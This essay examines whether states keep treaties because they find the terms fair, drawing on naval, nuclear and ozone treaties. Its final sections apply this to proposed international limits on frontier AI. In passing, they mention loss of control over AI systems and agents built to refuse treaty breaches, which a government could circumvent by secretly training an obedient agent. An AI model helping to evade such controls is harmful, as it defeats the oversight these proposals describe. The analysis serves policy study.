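Citizens may mean different things by fair terms. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) distinguishes equality, under which everyone receives the same, from equity, under which rewards reflect contributions. In a survey of a national sample of Americans, people who emphasised equity cared far more about whether other countries were doing their part, and were much less likely to support American involvement abroad when other countries were not paying their fair share. Presidents Obama and Trump both made this complaint about allies' military spending. So a country that gains the most from an agreement can still think it unfair if it pays most of the costs.

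Brutger and Rathbun argue in *Fair Share?* (2021) that Americans find a trade agreement much more unfair when it leaves the United States behind than when it leaves another country behind. Someone who objected to inequality as such would object in both cases. But the result doesn't show that Americans fear foreign power, since people often notice unfairness more readily when they are its victims.

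This asymmetry varies within a country. In *Fairness According to Whom?*, Lobo and Brutger (2025) expected Black Americans to worry less than white Americans about falling behind other countries, because Black Americans had not enjoyed the same social, economic and political privileges. Their national survey experiment strongly supported this, finding that Black Americans were more inclined to judge trade agreements by whether both countries benefited. A government may therefore give more or less weight to the gap in benefits between countries when it comes to depend on different voters.

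If each side favours the standard that suits it, there may be no division that both think fair. A might claim 9 of the 12 that the river agreement produces because it carries most of the traffic, while B claims 6 because the two countries are equals. Their claims add up to 15, so any division will leave at least one country thinking it received too little. The veil of ignorance removes this difficulty in theory, but real negotiators know which country they represent. They may find it easier to agree on a procedure, such as arbitration by someone they choose together. A country that accepts the procedure as fair has a reason to comply even if it thinks it deserved a larger share.

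## What does the record of past treaties show?

The American legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. If he was right, states keep thousands of agreements that nobody could force them to keep. But a government may keep a treaty without thinking it fair. It may be acting out of self-interest or routine, or the treaty may require only what the government would have done anyway.

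### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody seems to have produced evidence for Henkin's claim, and that doing so would be hard. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh its compliance against its violations. The realist claim that states keep treaties only when it suits them is no easier to test, because someone can always find an interest that compliance served.

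Chayes and Chayes adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, and give several reasons why it is plausible. Recalculating costs and benefits takes time that officials don't have, so they follow the established rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. Governments have also spent years bargaining to make the terms fit their interests. The officials who negotiated a treaty may later have to run it, and would find a breach personally embarrassing. States also feel obliged to keep agreements they have signed. This last reason comes closest to what Rawls wanted, but an official can feel bound by a treaty that she thinks is unfair.

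Chayes and Chayes think that states often breach treaties without having calculated that they would benefit. The terms may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry them out, or social and economic conditions may change faster than it can respond. For example, a country that has promised to halve its factories' mercury emissions may have no instruments to measure them. Punishing it would not help, so the other parties would do better to clarify the rule, pay for the instruments and publish everyone's results. Political scientists call this approach the managerial school.

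Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She finds equally few mistakes at school concerts in a district that cut rehearsals by 75% and in one that cut nothing, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect the parties to break.

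Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value the next period's benefits at 95% of this period's. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation stops either from cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. So a high rate of compliance with little punishment may mean only that states have limited themselves to shallow treaties.

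Cold War arms control fits this account well. In the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly committed to what they already planned to do. SALT II, which never entered into force, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their agreements became deeper. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in 1994, they also made sanctions nearly automatic.

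The treaties that ended the Cold War fit the theory of Downs and colleagues less well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987 and to cut their strategic warheads by about 40% in 1991, with no formal penalties for breach. Downs and colleagues accept that these look like deep agreements with little enforcement, but doubt their depth because the Soviet government that would have built the extra missiles was disappearing. This is reasonable, but it sets aside the cases that count most against their theory. These cases are also relevant to Rawls, who expected a state whose aims had changed to keep terms it would once have broken. But the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy, so its restraint is weak evidence of whether its leaders thought the terms fair.

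Compliance with a shallow treaty isn't evidence of a government's motives, because a fair-minded government and a selfish one will both keep it. Compliance with a deep treaty that a government could profit from breaking would be better evidence, but if Downs and colleagues are right, negotiators try not to write such treaties.

### Do treaties change what states do?

The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein studied the same problem statistically, using a rule of the International Monetary Fund. A government that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's charter promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as purchases of imports, and not to run several exchange rates at once. Governments can delay accepting the rule indefinitely, so researchers can compare those that have accepted it with those that have not.

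Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for differences in their economies. They were also more likely to comply when other countries in their region did. We would expect this if governments needed assurance that others would comply, although they may simply have been competing with their neighbours for investors.

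Von Stein replied in 2005 that Article VIII might mainly screen for governments that were willing to comply anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 countries accept it, and 45 of them leave payments free, compared with 20 of those that stay out. If 43 of those 45 already left payments free when they accepted, the rule contributed to the gap only if it led the other two to lift their restrictions or kept some of the 43 from reimposing restrictions. Von Stein noted that the Fund had encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. When she modelled the decision to accept together with the decision to comply, little of the rule's apparent effect remained.

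Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year by matching countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and they still found an effect. But their method can match countries only on what researchers have measured, which doesn't include things like a finance minister's convictions. Von Stein tries to allow for such hidden differences in her model, but her results depend on assumptions about how those differences are distributed. The exchange did not settle how much the rule constrained the countries that accepted it.

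Neither result would show much about why states comply. If treaties screen, some states may join because they already accept the terms as fair, and these would be Rawls's willing compliers. If treaties constrain, they may do so by giving states a reputation to lose, in which case states comply out of self-interest. Screening does create a problem for anyone who hopes that a treaty will lead states to accept terms they don't already accept.

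The legal scholar Thomas Franck made the most direct case that acceptance matters. In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" on states when they believe it came about and operates through the right process. He thought the pull was stronger when a rule was clear, carried recognised signs of authority, treated like cases alike, and followed the accepted procedures for making rules. In a 1995 book, he treated fairness as having two parts, legitimacy and fair distribution.

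Franck's account can explain why a government would keep an agreement after losing the argument over it. The account is hard to test because each property he identifies also helps a state that cares only about its own interests. A clear rule, for example, is easier to accept as legitimate, but it also makes a breach easier to spot and harder to excuse. To show that legitimacy has a separate effect, a researcher would have to measure officials' beliefs about a rule before seeing whether they keep it.

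States can comply with a treaty that fails to achieve its aims. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the whaling convention, whose parties respected their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examined whether treaties achieve their aims. It reviewed 224 quantitative studies and pooled 199 estimates from 82 of them in a meta-analysis. The evidence covers 53 treaties. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

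Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against the managerial school, which relies on transparency, and against the hope that inspection alone will assure willing states. But governments may add penalties to the treaties whose results they already care most about, in which case those treaties would have done better anyway. Even if the penalties do cause the improvement, they may work either by deterring cheats or by reassuring willing states.

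Treaties also seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change what governments regard as normal, which would be a quick version of Rawls's moral learning. A simpler explanation, based on von Stein's objection, is that governments sign after they have decided to change course.

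Averages across dozens of treaties leave out the details that could distinguish these explanations. Histories of individual treaties show what officials argued about and what they did when conditions changed. Three treaties that limited a technology are especially useful because they differed greatly in how they treated national standing.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The parties agreed to scrap ships, to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and to limit any they did build to 35,000 tons each.

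All three countries saved money, and Japan arguably gained the most. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the United States could easily have outbuilt it, so Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it much harder for either to fight a war near Japan.

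Katō's own naval adviser, Katō Kanji, was furious. Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. Japan had asked for 70% of American tonnage, which would have left the American fleet 43% stronger. At 60%, the American fleet was 67% stronger. The ratio also publicly ranked Japan below two Western powers, only three years after those powers had helped keep a clause on racial equality out of the League of Nations covenant. In 1931 an American codebreaker, Herbert Yardley, revealed that his office had read the delegation's telegrams during the talks, so the Americans had known that Tokyo would settle for 60%.

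The treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments relied on naval attachés, published plans and spies, and missed a great deal. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced, and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. When American officials suspected violations, domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

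Some of the other examples that Downs and colleagues give are weaker evidence of cheating. The battleship *Yamato* was nearly twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in November 1937, almost a year after the treaty had expired, so it was not a violation. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the treaty allowed 33,000 for converted ships, but the Americans claimed the difference under another clause, which allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. This looks more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. But ambiguity doesn't explain the *Atago*, and the cruisers do support the claim that governments cheated on purpose.

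The parties also shifted their rivalry to ships that the treaty did not limit in number, especially heavy cruisers. A conference in London in 1930 extended the limits to these ships. Japan was allowed nearly 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall and equal tonnage in submarines, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Officers who opposed the limits accused the government of overriding the navy's constitutional right to advise the emperor. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died of his wounds the next year. In 1932 young naval officers murdered Inukai Tsuyoshi, who was then prime minister. The navy minister then forced the leading supporters of the treaties into retirement.

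When talks resumed in 1934, Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits ended for everyone at the end of 1936.

Resentment at the ratio explains some of what Japan did. It asked for equality even though it couldn't have afforded to match the Americans if they had built up to the limit. A government that cared only about the balance of forces would have had good reason to keep a rule that held a much richer rival to a ratio of 5 to 3. After the treaty ended, the United States eventually outbuilt Japan many times over, as Katō Tomosaburō had feared.

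Resentment at the battleship ratio can't explain when Japan left the treaty, because the ratio hadn't changed since Japan signed. France also disliked its ratio, which put it level with Italy at about a third of British strength, but it never gave notice that it would leave. Japan, unlike France, was seeking to expand in China. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its leaders expected the United States to oppose further expansion. In March 1934 they also saw Congress vote to build the American navy up to the treaty limits, after years of building much less than the treaty allowed. Both the unequal terms and its changed strategy gave Japan reason to leave.

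The treaty's Japanese supporters had defended it mainly as prudent, arguing that Japan would lose an arms race. They had no good answer for officers who had stopped believing this, and nobody had ever addressed those officers' complaint about unequal standing. A fairer ratio might have weakened the officers' case at home, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied a government that meant to dominate East Asia.

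### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, divides its members even more sharply. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them help in developing it. Under Article VI, every party agrees to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and disarmament.

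The nuclear powers gain most visibly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they keep their weapons and face fewer rivals. But a country without the bomb also gains if its neighbours don't build one. If neither Brazil nor Argentina builds a bomb, both avoid an expensive arms race that would make neither safer. For such pairs, the treaty helps to solve an assurance problem, whatever the five nuclear powers do.

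Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. At first they mainly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq was able to run a secret weapons programme while remaining a member. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Laboratory analysis worked better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

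North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, under Soviet pressure and hoping to get Soviet reactors. When the IAEA asked to see more sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of how past treaties end, notes that many members still don't recognise the withdrawal and that no other state has used the NPT's exit clause.

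Many members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty may never have wanted nuclear weapons, which could explain why the treaty looks so stable, with only one exit among 191 parties in more than fifty years. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes the pessimists' argument that states join because they have little intention of building nuclear weapons, so the treaty is a result of their restraint and not its cause. Sweden, for example, gave up its weapons research at about the time it signed. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991.

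A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, raises the possibility that statistics can never identify the treaty's effect. Almost every state has joined, so there are few outsiders for comparison, and those few are unusual. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and each had a dangerous neighbour and already had a nuclear programme.

Pressure from powerful states and substitutes for nuclear weapons explain much of the remaining restraint. Japan and Germany could build nuclear weapons quickly, but they have American protection instead. South Korea was pursuing a weapon in the 1970s and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 only after the United States had threatened to reduce its support.

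The unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have still drawn constant complaints. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called them "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, soon after India tested five devices. Members that promised never to acquire nuclear weapons object that the nuclear powers are not pursuing disarmament as Article VI requires. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which removed the threat that it might lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

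These complaints came up again at the 2026 review conference, one of the meetings held about every five years to assess the treaty. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the drafts and lists what negotiators cut from the disarmament section. They dropped a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which had just expired. They also dropped criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely.

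Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, even while accusing one another of building up their arsenals and testing illegally. Many other members disliked the result, but the immediate cause of the conference's failure was a sentence saying that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

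Both sides could appeal to the treaty. The United States and its allies pointed to the IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and to uranium enriched beyond any civilian need. Iran replied that nuclear-armed states had bombed a country without nuclear weapons while ignoring their own duty to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both the war with Iran and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The earlier failures had similar immediate causes. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

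After the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their commitments if the nuclear powers did not disarm. So far, though, the states that complain most about unfairness have not been the ones that break the rules. Ireland, New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa publicly criticised the nuclear powers' inflexibility but have stayed without nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which sought nuclear weapons while party to the treaty, had enemies to deter or ambitions to pursue.

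Unfairness seems to weaken the treaty in other ways. Brazil has refused to accept the Additional Protocol until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and Egypt has refused it while Israel stays outside the treaty. So members with a grievance keep their existing commitments but resist new ones, including inspections that would reassure other members. If one of them later faced a serious threat, its officials could readily argue that the nuclear powers broke the bargain first. The treaty has not yet faced several such cases at once.

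### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out and added other chemicals. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, says that the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

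Rich countries had a great deal to gain from the Montreal Protocol. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had made the same cuts alone, so it had little incentive to free-ride. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was also developing substitutes and had come to support international limits.

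Downs and colleagues use the protocol as an example of a shallow treaty. They cite economists who found that it mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This was a fair judgment about rich countries in 1996, but it applies less well to what followed. China and India expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, so giving up the cheapest coolant was a real departure from their plans.

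China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, arguing that rich countries had caused almost all of the damage to the ozone layer and should pay for the remedy. The original protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals ten more years to cut their use. In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed extra cost of switching to substitutes in developing countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent billions of dollars.

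The arrangement also handled the relative status of countries better than the treaties on warships and nuclear weapons did. Rich and poor countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. The protocol's differences in treatment favour the poorer countries, and most of them were temporary. Developing countries that met their targets later than rich ones were following an agreed schedule. The warship treaty gave Japan no comparable way to earn a higher ratio.

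The protocol also put pressure on countries to join. Parties had to stop buying controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, then stop selling to them, and later stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the limits anyway. As more countries joined, those still outside lost more of their market. Without the restrictions, countries would have had reason to free ride, but the loss of trade made it costly to stay out.

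Fairness and self-interest are very hard to separate here, because a payment that covers a country's costs both answers its complaint about who caused the damage and makes it profitable to comply. India's stated reasons were about fairness, but a government that cared only about money would also have had good reason to give them. The fund's history at least shows that an appeal to fairness can succeed when the sum is small and the rich countries gain so much that they can easily afford it.

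Changing circumstances mostly helped the Montreal Protocol. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 made the threat vivid, and substitutes were cheaper than industry had predicted. A large majority of the parties can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. Chayes and Chayes stress the value of such provisions, since formal amendments bind only the states that ratify them.

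In the mid-1990s Russia announced that it could not meet its deadline for ending CFC production. Its economy had collapsed, so this was a clear case of incapacity. The other parties arranged international funding to close its factories and restricted its CFC exports in the meantime. This combined the managerial school's remedy with the threat that Downs and colleagues think necessary. Russia stopped production by the end of 2000.

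Detecting breaches of the Montreal Protocol relies mainly on each government's own reports, but atmospheric measurements provide a check that no government controls. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical illegally to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The government had little to gain from protecting small foam producers, so the episode was a mild test of its motives. But the treaty recovered from a breach because its own members responded, which is close to Rawls's definition of stability.

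### How treaties let states leave

Most treaties that limit weapons or pollution give members a lawful way out. A government that stops accepting the terms can then leave openly and need not cheat. Finke reviewed the exit terms of several such treaties and found none that set out in advance when the whole agreement should end because it had achieved its purpose. Most deal with the case of a member that wants to leave before then:

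| Treaty | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Who has given notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None needed, but no exit before the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | 6 months | United States |
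| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | 3 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | None needed, after four years | 1 year | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None needed, after three years | 1 year | United States (twice) |

A long notice period for withdrawal gives the other parties time to prepare, so the state that leaves gains less by surprise. It also makes some governments reluctant to join. Finke cites an analysis of 86 international agreements in which about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. The NPT falls in this group, even though a country's decision to build nuclear weapons could alarm its neighbours more than almost any other change.

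The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, so that neither country could hope to attack and survive retaliation. Chayes and Chayes predicted in 1993 that a violation would provoke hostility in every area of relations. Instead of violating the treaty, the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, saying it needed defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. President Putin called this a mistake, but signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with the United States less than six months later.

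Because the United States withdrew lawfully, the two countries avoided much of the mistrust that secret cheating would have caused, but the limit on missile defences was no more stable for it. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was too weak for an arms race, and the United States, as the stronger party, left once the treaty had become an obstacle. This is how Rawls expected a modus vivendi to end. The American government argued only that the terms belonged to another era, not that they had been unfair.

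Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. All five are democracies that had joined a ban its supporters defended on moral grounds. But Russia had never joined, and after it invaded Ukraine they no longer felt safe following a rule that their most dangerous neighbour did not follow. Their governments may still have thought the ban was a good rule for countries at peace with their neighbours. Rawls similarly allowed for nuclear deterrence against outlaw states.

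## Could limits on frontier AI be kept voluntarily?

The five countries that left the landmine ban did so because a dangerous neighbour had never accepted it. Governments that want to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) also worry that a rival could accept the limits and then train a forbidden system in a building that looks like any other data centre. If the system were powerful enough, the countries that had kept the agreement might have no chance to respond.

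### What governments have agreed and what others propose

No agreement among states yet limits how capable an AI system may be. The nearest thing is a set of talks that the United States and China announced in September 2026, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House statement refers to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, while the statement from China's State Council uses "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and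 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, saying that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

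For now, this pledge looks like what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement, because generals in both countries already have good reasons to keep control of their own weapons. It would become a deep one if machines made decisions so much faster than people that waiting for an officer meant losing a battle. The pledge would also be very hard to check, because someone who sees a missile launched cannot tell whether an officer thought about the decision or merely approved what an AI system recommended.

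Researchers and campaigners want much more than talks. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and governments can count chips more easily than judge a model's dangers. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ operations to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues would allow developers to exceed a threshold only with audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

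Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to control it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two well-known models of 2025, each took four or five times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025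 to agree to the plan.

### What would keep states compliant

Finke expects the least from enforcement. He imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then have few material reasons to comply, and the main one would be the damage a breach would do to their reputations. He notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with countries without it, which is uncertain. A country whose AI systems could make most of what it used to import would lose little if others stopped trusting it.

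Finke's agreement would end after five years unless its members renewed it. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not accept these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based this period on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider with enough chips to train at the limit started building one, members that had to give longer notice might still be bound when it opened. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

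This reasoning suits a threat from outside the agreement better than one from inside it. Either the United States or China could give notice, spend four months preparing its data centres, and start training the day it was free to. The other would have the same four months, which might prevent a surprise but would leave little time to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues' team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, describes much tougher exit terms in a post about countries that refuse to join. A country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters of chips. If it later raced towards superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A small country might have to accept this, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China help to dismantle its own data centres after it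 decided to leave.

The team relies mainly on controlling chips. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three Korean and American companies dominate the supply of a special kind of memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore stop almost any other country from building a frontier model. But this would put pressure only on countries outside the coalition. The United States and China would each still hold large numbers of chips, and each would depend on verification and on the other's fear of a race.

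The United States already uses the chip supply against China. According to AsiaOne, the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, China will lose one of its reasons to stay in a future agreement.

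An older idea is to exclude countries from trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met minimum standards. Other countries would refuse to import goods from supply chains that used AI from an uncertified country, and a country might have to adopt this ban to be certified itself. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual free-rider problem, because states would have to act together to *avoid* enforcing the rules. The proposal resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol but would be harder to apply, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell which AI system helped to design it. It also does not cover military AI.

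The remaining approach builds compliance into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip. States could use it to prove to one another what they had done with the chip. They would respond to a breach by other means. They could also set the processors to block forbidden computations, under rules that could be changed only if all the major states signed the update. An official who wanted to cheat would then have to bypass the block as well as persuade her colleagues.

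*Treaty-Following AI* proposes something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. States would design these agents to follow instructions unless that would breach a treaty. A government can breach a treaty secretly only if those it orders to do so comply, and these agents would refuse. But a government that wanted to cheat could secretly train another agent that would obey.

All these mechanisms would give states reasons to comply whether or not they thought the terms were fair. How well the mechanisms worked would depend on which country was ahead in AI.

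### If another country takes the lead

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Such a small lead could change hands during an agreement that lasted five years, and each mechanism would then depend on something different:

| What keeps states compliant | Survives a change of leader if | Fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | The new leader needs other countries' trust | Advanced AI makes it nearly self-sufficient |
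| Control of chips | It still needs foreign factories | It has built its own supply chain |
| Exclusion from trade | It sells a lot to the other members | Its home market is large enough |
| Verification through chips | The others have time to respond to a breach | A short head start is enough to win |

Control of chips could last if the major powers depended on one another. Aarne and Petrie mention that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make advanced chips alone. A country that took the lead would still need its rivals' factories. But a country that has just been cut off from foreign chips has good reason to avoid this dependence.

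### When a breach brings a lasting advantage

In the border valley example, the threat of retaliation failed when a breach brought a lasting advantage. Many people think AI could bring such an advantage, because a country with better systems could use them to develop still better ones and to improve its weapons, and its rivals might never catch up.

Aarne and Petrie model this danger with two rival blocs. If both keep the agreement, each gets 1. If one breaks it, they race, and the winner gains a lasting dominance that it values at *W*. The loser gets 0. The race may also end in a catastrophe, such as a great war or the loss of control over the AI systems, and then both get 0. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, and let *q* be the chance that the side that broke the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. A self-interested country will keep the agreement if

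*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that *W* might be 1.5 and *p* might be 0.1. A country then gains by breaking the agreement only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. They think good verification could keep its chance much closer to 50%, because the other side would start racing as soon as it detected the breach. But this threshold depends heavily on how much the country wants to dominate. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

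If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, a country will comply even if it is sure it would win the race. From the inequality, this happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*W*, which is correct only when *W* is 2. The mistake matters most when the prize is large. If *W* is 4, fear alone keeps a country compliant only when it puts the chance of catastrophe above 75%, not 25% as their formula implies.

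They also assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. A country that expected to keep half of what it had under the agreement, even after losing, would have less to fear. In the original example, it would break the agreement if it had a 61% chance of winning.

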